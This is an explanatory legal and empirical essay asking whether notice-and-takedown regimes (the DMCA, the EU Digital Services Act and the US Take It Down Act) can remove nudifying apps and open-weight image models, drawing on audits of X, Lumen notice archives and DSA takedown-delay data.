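# Notice and Takedown as a Precedent for Removing Nudifying Apps and Open-Weight Models

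## How notice and takedown works, and how nudifying software reaches its users

Notice and takedown is a procedure in which a website or other online host removes an item after someone reports it as unlawful. The best-known version is section 512 of the US Copyright Act. Congress added it in October 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to deal with unauthorised copies of works such as music, films and software. Similar rules now cover more than copyright. In the European Union, hosts must accept reports about any kind of illegal content. Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on request, meaning nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent.

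Many of the fake images are made with nudifying apps, which are programs or websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Miers (2025) traces the US statute on intimate images to October 2023, when classmates of two high school students ran the students' social media photos through such tools. A platform can delete the resulting pictures once a victim reports them, but that doesn't remove the app or the AI model inside it, which may be a file that anyone can download.

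People who think the same procedure could remove the tool point to copyright as the precedent. Here, "precedent" means a track record of more than 25 years of hosts removing things from the internet on request, together with a legal template that legislators can copy. The template may be easy to copy even if its record is poor. Lawyers normally use the word for a court ruling that binds later courts, but no ruling on copyright notices binds anybody on nudifying apps.

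### The DMCA procedure, step by step

Section 512 protects four kinds of service: networks that merely carry data, caches that keep temporary copies, hosts that store what users upload, and search engines or directories that link to it. Subsection (c) gives hosts a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for users' material if they meet set conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain", in which internet companies escape most liability for their customers' infringements in exchange for helping copyright owners get the infringing copies removed.

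The statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, sets the conditions a host must meet. A host must designate an agent to receive notices and register that agent with the Copyright Office. If it learns of an infringing item, or of facts that make infringement apparent, it must act promptly. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. When it receives a proper notice, it must respond "expeditiously" to remove the item or disable access to it. Congress did not specify a number of hours. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's guide *Section 512 of Title 17*, the time allowed depends on the type and size of the service, so a large service generally has less time.

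A valid notice has six parts:

1. the signature of the copyright owner or an authorised agent;
2. the copyrighted work at issue;
3. the infringing item, with enough information for the host to find it, which in practice often means a web address;
4. the sender's contact details;
5. a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

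The threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to have authority to speak for the owner, not to the claim that the item infringes. A seriously defective notice does not count as giving the host knowledge of infringement. But if the notice at least identifies the work and the item and includes contact details, the host must try to obtain the missing parts before it can ignore the notice.

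After removing an item, the host must promptly tell the uploader, who may send a counter-notice, a formal reply that the removal was a mistake. The uploader has to give a name, address and telephone number, swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the host removed the item by mistake or misidentification, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. When the host receives a counter-notice, it must pass it to the complainant and restore the item 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant reports having sued the uploader. Even a plainly mistaken notice can therefore keep an item offline for two weeks after the uploader objects. A host that skips these steps loses its immunity from the uploader's claims over the removal.

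Anyone who knowingly sends a materially false infringement claim or counter-notice owes damages, including legal fees, to the people injured when the host relies on it. This is the section's main penalty for abuse, but it applies only if the sender knew the claim was false, and an injured person must be willing to sue.

A host must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It need not monitor its service or look for infringement, so Section 512 has no stay-down rule, which would require hosts to keep copies of a removed item from returning. An owner who finds the same film on the same site a week later may have found what the U.S. Copyright Office calls "a different instance", and has to send another notice.

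The copyright version of notice and takedown has two limits that matter for intimate images and for software. First, compliance is voluntary. A host that ignores every notice doesn't violate section 512 but gives up its safe harbour, and the copyright owner must then sue and prove that the host is liable for what its users did, a question the US Supreme Court took up for internet providers in *Cox v. Sony*. Second, only a copyright owner or the owner's agent can send a notice, and the owner of a photograph is usually whoever took it. A student whose classmate took a photo of them and fed it to a nudifying app most likely cannot use the DMCA at all.

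### Two newer versions of the rule

The EU's notice and takedown rule is Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, reproduced in *Art. 16 DSA* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Any person or organisation may report any item they consider illegal, whether or not it harms them. The notice must explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location, and include a statement of good faith. Senders normally add a name and email address, though reports of sexual offences against children may be anonymous. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the outcome and how to contest it.

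EU hosts, like American ones, lose their legal protection if they know about unlawful material and leave it up. Under the DSA, a notice creates that knowledge only if a diligent host could see that the item is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". The DSA relies on other laws to define what is illegal, such as the AI Act's ban on nudification apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

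The American rule for intimate images is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Section 2 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images in defined circumstances. Under the removal procedure in Section 3, the depicted person, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed written request with enough information to locate the image, a brief statement of their good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing these requirements on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

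| | DMCA, section 512(c) | DSA, Article 16 | Take It Down Act, section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Copyright owner or agent | Anyone | Person depicted or their representative |
| Time to act | "Expeditiously" | "Timely" | 48 hours |
| Further copies | New notice for each | New notice for each | Reasonable efforts on known identical copies |
| Uploader's reply | Counter-notice; item returns in 10 to 14 business days | Host must give reasons; no fixed date for return | None in the Act |
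| Check on false notices | Perjury clause on authority; damages for knowing falsehood | Statement of good faith | Statement of good faith |
| What the host risks | Loss of safe harbour | Loss of liability protection; fines of up to 6% of global turnover | Up to $53,088 per violation |

Miers objects that the American rule borrows the DMCA's outline but drops its safeguards. The Act's text supports this on two points, since it doesn't require anyone to swear to a claim under penalty of perjury and gives the uploader no formal way to contest a removal. The Act also protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals, so a platform risks little by deleting a lawful picture but risks a penalty by keeping an unlawful one. Platforms will therefore probably err towards deletion.

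Miers also objects that requesters may describe an image loosely, but the Take It Down Act differs less from copyright law on this point. Both the Act and section 512 require information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the material. The U.S. Copyright Office interprets that phrase as often requiring specific web addresses, and nothing obvious prevents the FTC or a court from reading the newer Act the same way.

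The rule on copies is less clear. Miers reads it as a soft duty to monitor, since a platform cannot remove duplicates without searching for them. The FTC's guidance for businesses states that victims need not report duplicates and that the platform must find and remove them within the same 48 hours. It also suggests hashing, which computes a short digital fingerprint of a file so that a system can recognise the file when it reappears. But the guidance only asks platforms to "consider" hashing to block later uploads, so the Act falls somewhere between the DMCA and full stay-down. A month into enforcement, Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) still described the meaning of "reasonable efforts" on copies as unclear.

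A more basic doubt is whether section 3 covers AI fakes at all. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the criminal part of the Act has separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could infer that Congress left fakes out of the removal duty. The opposite reading looks stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC enforces the law on that reading. It is also an open question whether a platform facing an FTC case could use Section 230 as a defence. That US statute shields online services from many claims over what their users post, and the Act's removal provisions do not mention it.

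These rules cover images and barely touch the tools that make them. On 20 May 2026, one day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifying tools because they seemed to have no process for victims to request the removal of images on their sites. In its template letter (FTC, 2026), the agency said it had reason to believe each site was a "covered platform" under the Act, but it made no formal finding of a violation. It also warned that other laws might apply. A company could apparently answer the charge about removal requests by adding a request form and leaving the tool running, since the right that section 3 gives victims is to have a depiction removed and does not cover the program that made it.

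### Four ways the software reaches people

The effect of removing software depends on where it runs. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe a trained model on its own as "an inert artifact", useful only to technical experts with substantial computing resources until somebody builds a service around it. Developers can run that service on their own servers, package it as a downloadable app, or release it for others to modify and run. Nudifying software reaches users in all of these ways, and it helps to distinguish four versions.

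Some nudifying tools are websites that run the model on the operator's server. The visitor uploads a photograph and gets a picture back, but never downloads the model. The site may have no ordinary listing, only a search result, an advertisement or a link in a chat group. If a search engine drops the result, new visitors have more trouble finding the site, but anyone who knows the address can still use it. If the company that rents out the server ends the contract, the tool stops for every user at once, though the operator still has the model and can rent another server.

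Some nudifying apps in stores send the photograph to a server that alters it, so the program on the phone may be little more than a camera button and a payment screen. Delisting means removing an app, page or model from a store, search index or repository, and it does not delete the copies that users already have. When a store delists the app, new customers cannot install it there, updates through the store end, and the operator loses the store's payment system. People who already have the app can keep using it for as long as the server runs, unless the store also disables installed copies. The same server can also support a website, so the operator may lose customers but still be able to offer the service.

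**An adapter in a model repository.** Users upload and download AI models on repositories such as Hugging Face and Civitai. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces, for example so that it depicts a particular person. It doesn't work without the larger model. If the repository deletes the adapter, its page, sample pictures and download link disappear, and if the site also generates images for visitors, the adapter stops working there. Anyone who downloaded the adapter can still use it on their own computer and, because the file is small, easily post it elsewhere. The larger model also remains available.

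An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine, because its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are public. Most people who download a general-purpose image model of this kind have nothing to do with nudifying, but the same weights can be used for it. Running one is also easier than Lee and colleagues' description might suggest, since many image models run on a home computer with a good graphics card and free software. Deleting the weights from a repository stops new downloads from that page, including by lawful users, and breaks any program that fetches the file from that address. Existing copies still work, because they don't need a connection to anyone's server.

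Some of these forms are built from others. The operator of a nudifying website may have started from an open-weight model and a few adapters downloaded long ago, in which case deleting the originals from the repository would not interrupt the website.

### Four conditions for a takedown to work

The copyright procedure makes several assumptions about the item named in a notice. They hold well enough for an unauthorised copy of a film on a video site that they are easy to overlook. For software, each assumption can fail independently of the others.

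Notice and takedown assumes that someone can judge an item unlawful by looking at it, because the host has to decide quickly, usually without a court. Under the DSA, a notice gives the host knowledge only if the illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis. This is already difficult for intimate images, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented, so the Take It Down Act has platforms act on the depicted person's signed statement. A weights file is even harder to judge, because it is a long list of numbers that doesn't show what anyone will make with it. An app or an adapter may be easier to judge from its description, advertisements or sample images, if the uploader has been honest in them.

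Notice and takedown depends on someone who is entitled to complain being able to say where the material is. Copyright owners know their own works and can search for them, or pay a company to do it. A victim of a nudifying app typically finds a picture and may not know which tool made it, and the Take It Down Act lets the victim report only the picture. Of the three laws discussed here, the DSA lets the most people complain, since any person or group may report an item, including a researcher who has never appeared in a fake image. But the notice must still give an exact location, and a tool shared in private chats or run on someone's laptop has no public address.

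*The host has something to lose.* Hosts comply with copyright notices because they want to keep the safe harbour. A large app store or a well-known repository has revenue and a legal department, and will take a penalty of $53,088 per violation seriously. An anonymous operator with servers in another country will take it seriously only if the FTC can find them and collect the money. The threat also has to be legally sound, because immunity in return for removals is worth very little to a host that can show it isn't liable for what its users upload.

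*Continued use depends on the hosted copy.* When a platform deletes an intimate image, people can no longer see it there, which is most of what the victim wanted, even if some viewers saved a copy. A saved copy of a tool matters more, because its owner can use it to make new images of new people. A nudifying website meets this condition, since its users lose the tool when the server is shut down, at least until the operator finds another. A store app meets it only if someone also shuts down the server behind it. Adapters and open-weight models do not meet it for anyone who already has the file. Taking them down can at most slow the arrival of new users, and how much depends on how easily a newcomer can find the same file elsewhere.

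## Audits: reporting test images and checking what is removed

The most direct way to learn whether a host acts on reports is to post something, report it and watch what happens. Researchers call this an audit. Unlike with a platform's own figures, they know each item's exact history, including when it was posted and reported. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) audited X, formerly Twitter, to compare two ways of reporting the same fake nudes, a copyright notice under the DMCA and a complaint under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. The University of Michigan, where most of the team work, announced that the paper would appear in October 2026 at CSCW, an academic conference on social computing.

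### The X audit

The researchers used an image generator to make five pictures, each showing a different fictional white woman, apparently in her mid-twenties to mid-thirties, nude from the waist up with her face visible. They ran the faces through a facial-recognition service and several reverse-image searches to check that none matched a real person. They then opened ten X accounts within three days of each other, with no biography or profile photo, and had them follow popular accounts about cooking, sports, photography and pets. Each account posted all five pictures with the same three pornographic hashtags and no caption, for a total of 50 posts.

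The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting the posts, to see whether X would find them on its own. Then, posing as the women in the pictures, they reported all 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity. A week later they reported the 25 posts from the other five accounts as copyright infringement. They filed a separate report for each post to make it more likely that X would handle each one individually, and they monitored the posts for 21 days.

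| | Copyright notice | X's nudity policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule behind the report | Section 512 of the Copyright Act | X's own policy |
| Only this form asks for | Street address, link to the original, legal declarations | Official ID |
| Posts that X removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, mean 20.3 | None within 21 days |
| Action against the posting accounts | Temporary suspension of all five | None |
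| Average views per post | 7.36 | 9.08 |

X's policy at the time was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who first posted such an image, but X did not even notify the five accounts in the nudity group.

Because the pictures, the platform and the style of account were the same in both groups, the result can't be explained by X finding one set of images more objectionable. The researchers attribute it to the law behind the copyright notice. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," the lead author, Qiwei Li, told the university's news service (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The paper describes the DMCA as a law that platforms must obey. Compliance is technically voluntary, but X evidently wanted to keep the safe harbour.

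The two reports differed in more than their legal force. The researchers wanted to use nearly the same short message for both, but in a pretest X asked for more information after receiving a brief copyright message, so they added the full legal declarations. The copyright reports therefore included a statement under penalty of perjury, while the nudity reports said only that the photo showed the sender, who did not consent to it. X may have acted on the copyright notices partly because they were more credible. The nudity form also lists an official ID among its requirements, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers met that requirement for women who do not exist. If a missing ID kept X from acting on the nudity reports, X never told the researchers, although it had asked for more information in the copyright pretest.

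A request under the Take It Down Act has legal force, like a copyright notice, but the sender makes only a signed statement of good faith, which is closer to the nudity report. The audit cannot separate the effect of legal force from that of the sender's statement, so it gives good but not conclusive grounds to expect that X will respond to requests under the Act as it did to DMCA notices.

### How much 25 reports can show

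The audit's zero removals in 25 reports are compatible with X removing one in ten of the posts that people report as non-consensual nudity. If X removes a fraction p of these posts and decides each report independently, the chance that it removes none of 25 is (1 − p)²⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.113. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the removal rate is therefore about 11%.

Even that bound is too tight, because the reports were not independent. The 25 posts came from five accounts and showed five pictures, and five complainants reported them. In the copyright group, X removed all the copies of any one picture within minutes of each other, which suggests it was making about five decisions, not 25. With five independent decisions, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 45%. If X left its whole nudity queue unread that month, there was only one decision, the bound is 95%,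 and the audit gives almost no information about other months.

The difference between the two groups is better supported. X removed every post from the five accounts with copyright notices and no post from the other five. If the type of report made no difference and the researchers had assigned the ten accounts to the groups at random, the probability of this split, counting each account as one unit, would be 1 in 252. The week's delay before the copyright reports is a weak alternative explanation, because the nudity reports were still open when X processed the copyright ones.

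X's score of 25 out of 25 on copyright may not carry over to other hosts. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of pirated video on Telegram, reports much lower removal rates under the same statute. Among publishers that valued detailed reports with supporting context, the median publisher saw DMCA removals for 31.4% of its reported posts, compared with 12.7% among those that wanted only a web address. These figures leave out channels where Telegram had explicitly confirmed a takedown, so its overall record may be better.

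The audit is also limited by its use of new accounts and fictional victims. The posts drew about eight views each and no likes or comments, and a platform that ranks complaints by how widely an image has spread might give such posts low priority. Real victims often report pictures that many people have already seen. However, for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 real victim-survivors, who described reporting as hostile, opaque and ineffective, with inconsistent responses. Thirteen interviews can't establish a removal rate, but they make it unlikely that X ignored the test reports only because the women were invented.

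In another pretest, the researchers posted two copies of the same picture, from a single account in one case and from two different accounts in the other, and sent a copyright notice for only one copy. X left the other copy up in both cases, which Section 512 allows. The Take It Down Act's duty on identical copies addresses this gap, at least on paper. It would not reach altered copies, and Li and colleagues note that people can edit an image to get past the digital fingerprints that platforms use for matching.

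### Copyright helps only whoever owns the picture

A copyright notice, which a victim might choose to send after reading about the audit, works for a selfie but fails when someone else took the picture. *X Marks the Spot*, an article from the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, points out that this excludes covert photographs altogether. The copyright procedure also doesn't address the sexual abuse involved or stop anyone from posting the image elsewhere.

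Filing a copyright complaint can also expose the victim. X passes the complainant's full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image, and each account suspended in the audit received an email containing the whole notice. The audit used invented names and randomly generated addresses, but a real victim would be sending their home address to someone who may be an abusive former partner.

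US copyright law requires a human author, so the researchers probably owned no copyright in the AI-generated nudes, yet X removed all 25. X seems to have checked that the notice was complete, but not whether the claim was valid. This would have helped a real victim with a weak claim, but it would also help someone who wanted to remove a lawful picture.

Li and colleagues accept these limits and do not recommend copyright as the remedy. They cite legal scholars who worry that using it to protect sexual privacy would distort the copyright system. They call instead for a federal law specific to intimate images that clearly defines victims' rights and requires platforms to remove images quickly. They mention the 48-hour limit in the Take It Down Act, which was still a bill when they wrote. X met that limit for every copyright notice in the audit, so it was able to remove images that quickly.

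The conclusion that platforms need a legal duty is stronger than one audit can establish, because hosts also respond to commercial pressure. CIPPIC gives the example of Pornhub, which overhauled its moderation after public outcry, lawsuits and Visa and Mastercard's decision to stop processing its payments. CIPPIC says reports of child sexual abuse material on the site fell from more than 13,000 in 2020 to three in 2021. The number of images may not have fallen as much as the number of reports, and several pressures came at the same time. Still, X's inaction on nudity reports doesn't show that only a statute could have changed it.

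Li now focuses more on what a statute might fail to do. According to Hindi, Li expects the Act to improve platforms' response but warns that mandatory fast removal could also remove lawful material. Victims will still have to search for their images, document them, file the requests and start again when an image appears on another site.

### Tests since the 48-hour duty began

The audit dates from 2024, before any federal law required X to act on a nudity report, so its finding of no removals is best read as a baseline. There is less evidence from after the Act's removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and it mostly concerns reporting forms. The news outlet Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May for a way to report fake intimate images. By the deadline it had found some way to report them on every platform except Apple, whose App Store let logged-in users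 report an app for "pornography" but had no specific option for fake nudes. X had added a menu item for reporting content under the Act.

Having a form is a minimal requirement, and some of the forms were hard to use. Bluesky required people to log in before reporting, so a victim without an account seemed to have no way to report. Snap's app had no option specific to deepfakes. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

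*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) traced the reporting process step by step on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. X's policy still covered pictures "taken" without consent and did not mention pictures that someone had created. The wording on Meta's platforms, X and Snapchat implied that a nude image had to involve revenge or harassment to qualify. Most of the seven tended to keep a reported image visible while they considered the complaint. The paper recommends instead that platforms remove the image as soon as the depicted person attests to it and let the uploader appeal. It also criticises platforms for hiding reported material only from the person who reported it. This could mislead an auditor as well as a victim, so auditors need to check removals from a different account.

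Neither check measured removals. As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have filed removal requests under the Act and timed the response. Repeating the X study would not be straightforward, because the Act gives the right to request removal to a real, identifiable person, so a platform could lawfully ignore a request about a fictional woman. A volunteer who agreed to have a fake nude posted for research could not honestly state that it was posted without consent. A sound test would probably have to follow real victims' requests, perhaps through a support line that logged when each request was sent and when the image disappeared.

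Official data could fill part of the gap. The FTC (2026) told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and to make requests easy to track, which should leave them with records of when each request arrived and its outcome. Since September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) has directed victims to a complaint site if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. Complaints will show where the system failed, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without the total number of requests. Harlan and colleagues point out that the Act does not require platforms to publish that total. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day the duty began, called on companies to add the figures to their transparency reports voluntarily.

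Advocates interviewed for Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) expected that court cases would be needed to make companies implement the Act properly. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that enforcement would probably be politically uneven, with platforms close to the Trump administration, especially X, facing few consequences even if they didn't comply. If so, a new audit of X alone could understate the Act's effect on companies with more to fear from the FTC.

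## Records of millions of notices: speed, completeness and mistakes

An audit follows a few dozen reports to one platform. To see what happens to material that people actually want removed, across many sites and years, researchers use Lumen, an archive of takedown notices at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Google and a handful of other companies voluntarily send Lumen copies of the notices they receive. The archive records who complained about which web addresses but not what happened next, so researchers have to check the addresses to find out.

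*A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined takedown notices for intimate images. Its lead author, Qiwei Li, also led the X audit. The team searched Lumen for terms such as "revenge porn" and "sextortion" and used the language model GPT-4 to discard irrelevant results. This left more than 54,000 DMCA reports from 2012 to 2024, which listed over 85 million web addresses. Most were commercial reports, in which performers or their agents wanted pirated copies of paid material removed. Only about 2,000 were non-commercial, meaning they concerned images made for private use or recorded illegally and then spread without consent.

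### Gone from search, still on the site

To measure removal, the researchers followed a recent subset of the reported addresses for about two months. Every day a script requested each page and recorded the server's status code. A code in the 300s or 400s, such as 404 for a missing page, counted as a removal. A code of 200 normally means that the page is working, but the script also looked for phrases such as "page not found" before counting the page as still up. A separate daily query checked whether Google still indexed the page. Many pages were still up when the study ended, so the researchers estimated how long pages lasted with the Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end.

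The final version of the paper, from February 2025, reports that more than half of the non-commercial addresses disappeared from Google Search within 48 hours. Removal from the host sites was much slower, with a median time of more than 45 days and only 5.39% of addresses gone within 48 hours. The first version, from September 2024, gave 4.02% for that last figure, which supports the same conclusion.

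Google can drop a page from its index on its own, but only the site's operator or its hosting company can take the picture offline. Dropping the page still helps the victim a good deal, because many people would find the picture only by searching for the victim's name. Techdirt describes the fear that people will find it this way as one of the harms victims suffer, which may affect their education, work and relationships.

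The 45-day figure does not measure how fast hosts respond to notices, although the paper's subtitle, which refers to the "inefficacy" of the DMCA, could suggest that it does. The notices about the most-reported sites went to Google, and the team had no record of whether anyone had also written to the sites. Li and colleagues consider their delay estimates conservative, because people often complain to the host first and turn to Google only when that fails. But for the same reason, pictures that hosts delete at once may never appear in the sample. The study is good evidence that pages usually stay up for weeks after someone has asked Google to delist them, but much weaker evidence of how hosts respond to a proper notice.

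The measurement can both overcount and undercount removals. A site that blocks automated visitors may return an error code in the 400s while its pages still open for people, and a gallery page may keep working after its operator has deleted the one picture at issue. The non-commercial group was also small (50 notices listing 3,483 addresses in the first version), and addresses in the same notice are likely to have the same outcome, so the second decimal place in 5.39% means very little.

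The sites themselves may explain much of the delay. In two years of non-commercial reports, 13 domains ranked in the top 20 both by number of reports and by number of addresses. Twelve of them were small by the standards of the adult industry, though they still drew millions of visits a month. Ten of the 13 offered a way to send a DMCA request. Li and colleagues argue that such sites have little public image to protect and few business reasons to comply. A nudifying website with an anonymous operator resembles these sites more than it resembles X, which removed every test image that the auditors reported under copyright law.

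Copyright notices in general show a similar gap. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Ibosiola et al., 2019) studied complaints, mostly from copyright owners, about more than a billion web addresses. According to Copyright Evidence's entry *Ibosiola et al. (2019b)*, 22% of the addresses became inaccessible within four weeks. Neither this study nor Li's compared the reported pages with similar pages that nobody had reported. Web pages also disappear for reasons unrelated to notices, so these low rates may overstate their effect.

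### Delays on five large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they remove something, including the dates it was posted and removed. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, collected the 2024 statements in which Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave illegality as the ground for removal. They left out X because of suspicious patterns in its data.

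They fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. The share of items still up after t days is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time an item stays online.

| Platform | Statements in the sample | Average time online (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

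Of the five platforms, only TikTok had a usable figure for non-consensual intimate images, also 6 days. On the fitted curve, a τ of 6 days means the platform removes about 28% of items within 48 hours of posting. The exponential curve fits the long delays poorly, and the real averages are probably higher than those in the table.

The statements about illegal content are a small and possibly unusual sample, because platforms classify more than 99% of their removals as breaches of their own terms, so that they do not have to assess whether the content is illegal. Most of YouTube's statements concern copyright, and a copyright complaint may come years after a video is uploaded.

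The delay starts when a user posts an item, while the 48 hours in the Take It Down Act start when a victim sends a request. Truong and colleagues note that the platforms' own reports for 2024 give a median response time of under 24 hours after notification. If those reports are right, most of the long delays come from the time before anyone reports the item or the platform finds it. A deadline for answering requests cannot shorten that time.

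To estimate the effect of the delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, with follower links taken from Twitter data. At each step an account may post something, reshare an item from its feed or do nothing. Illegal items spread like any others until the simulated platform deletes them from every feed. The researchers ran the model 70 times without removals and 70 times at each average delay they tested, from two hours to 739 days.

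Removal cut the spread of illegal items by about 95% to 100% when the average delay was below nine hours. When the delay averaged one day, removal cut views of illegal items, and the number of people who saw any, by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on the share of illegal items in people's feeds. The measured average delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all exceed 46 days. TikTok's and Facebook's are in the range where removal still has some effect, though less as the delay grows.

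These percentages come from a model, and some of its assumptions could matter a lot. It treats illegal items as no more appealing than legal ones, and it includes only posts from accounts a user follows, not recommended ones. It also leaves out people who save a picture and repost it after its removal. That omission is serious for intimate images and probably makes removal look more effective than it is.

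### What a 48-hour limit can save

How much a removal helps depends on how quickly people lose interest in the image. Suppose half of an image's remaining views would come in the first 6 hours after the victim reports it, half of the rest in the next 6 hours, and so on. The share of those views that would come within t hours of the report is then 1 − 2^(−t/6). Copyright removals in the X audit took between 13 and 25 hours. About 78% of the remaining views would come before a removal at 13 hours, about 94% before one at 25 hours, and 99.6% before one at 48 hours.

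The 6-hour half-life is assumed, not measured. Li and colleagues cite research in which popular Twitter hashtags lost attention after about 17 hours and online information often reached saturation within 30, so a few hours is a plausible figure for a post that spreads quickly on social media. A picture that comes up in searches for someone's name may collect views slowly for years. Longer half-lives give very different results:

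| Half of the remaining views come every | Already seen at 13 hours | At 25 hours | At 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 78% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 24 hours | 31% | 51% | 75% |
| 7 days | 5% | 10% | 18% |

If a platform takes the full 48 hours to remove a viral post, nearly everyone who was going to see the picture has already seen it. On an obscure site, removal after 48 hours prevents more than four-fifths of the remaining views, but the notice records show that obscure sites are the slowest to remove material. The calculation leaves out views before the report, which faster removal cannot prevent.

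People probably lose interest in a working tool much more slowly than in a single post, so an app in a store is likely closer to the bottom row of the table. Few of its eventual users would get it during a two-day delay in delisting. Delay matters for software mainly because everyone who downloads a model in those two days can keep it.

### How many notices are wrong

Fast removal is only useful if the notices are right. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million in the notices that Lumen received between May and October 2013. Each request was usually for the removal of one address. Almost all of the 108 million concerned Google Search, and automated systems seem to have sent nearly all of those. With a team of law students, the researchers checked the sample by hand, comparing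 the work that the sender claimed to own with the material at the address.

In 4.2% of the requests, the claimed work plainly did not match the material targeted. One request for the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and another, for the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. At that rate, about 4.5 million requests would have been misdirected over the whole six months. A larger group, 28.4% of the sample, raised some question about validity. The most common problem, found in 15.4% of requests, was a failure to meet the DMCA's requirements, nearly always because the sender had not properly identified the work or the allegedly infringing copy. Fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, was a possible defence in 7.3%.

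A notice counted as "questionable" may be badly drafted but still point to a real pirated copy, and over two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing or file-search sites where pirated copies are common. However, in 26% of cases the material was no longer available to inspect, and the coders assumed that the removal was justified unless something else suggested otherwise. A gift from Google helped to pay for the research, and Google has an interest in evidence that copyright owners send bad notices. Urban and colleagues state that neither of their funders influenced the work, and their assumption in favour of senders would tend to hide errors.

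A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, is closer to the case of a private person asking for a picture to be removed. Most of the requests came from individuals and small businesses acting for themselves, and 70.2% raised serious questions. But one person sent more than half of the sample, all probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the figure drops to 36.8%. A single determined sender can therefore change the error rate of a whole system, which an average across senders would not show.

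The volume has since grown much larger. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that copyright owners asked Google Search to remove more than five billion addresses in 2025, over three billion of them through one company that works for book publishers. Google removed about 54%. Another 35% were not in its index, and Google blocked them from appearing later. About 8% were duplicates, and Google took no action on about 3%. Excluding duplicates and addresses that were not in the index, Google granted about 95% of the requests.

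That 3% is a refusal rate, so it counts only the mistakes that Google noticed. At more than 14 million addresses a day, software must make most of the decisions. Among the refused requests, Google lists one from a woman who wanted court records delisted, claiming that her name was copyrightable, and one from a company that wanted to hide an employee's posts about unfair treatment. In an article for the American Bar Association, written around 2018, Google mentioned a doctor who claimed copyright in his own signature to remove a document about the suspension of his medical licence. Google said it was then approving more than 97% of Search complaints, with an average response time under six hours.

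### False notices and the lack of penalties

Some false notices are deliberate. In June 2026 a sender using a company's name told Google that a critical article in *Press Gazette*, a British trade magazine for journalists, had copied a Reddit post. The post was about a different subject. Google removed the article from its search results without telling the magazine, then restored it after a few days. The same company name appears on more than 10,000 requests, according to *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026). In 2023, senders copied articles about Russia from the British site *Byline Times*, posted them elsewhere with earlier dates, and claimed to own the originals.

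Waugh also interviewed Courtney Radsch, a researcher on media policy, who said that as far as she could tell nobody had ever used the law's penalties against people who target journalists in this way. Radsch overstates the law when she calls a false claim a felony, since the DMCA's perjury clause does not cover the claim of infringement itself. That leaves a suit for damages, which is hard to bring against someone who hides behind an invented company. Google declined to comment for the article, but it had previously told the magazine that most of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That is probably true of the billions of requests about pirated books and films, but it does little to help a small publisher targeted by a false claim.

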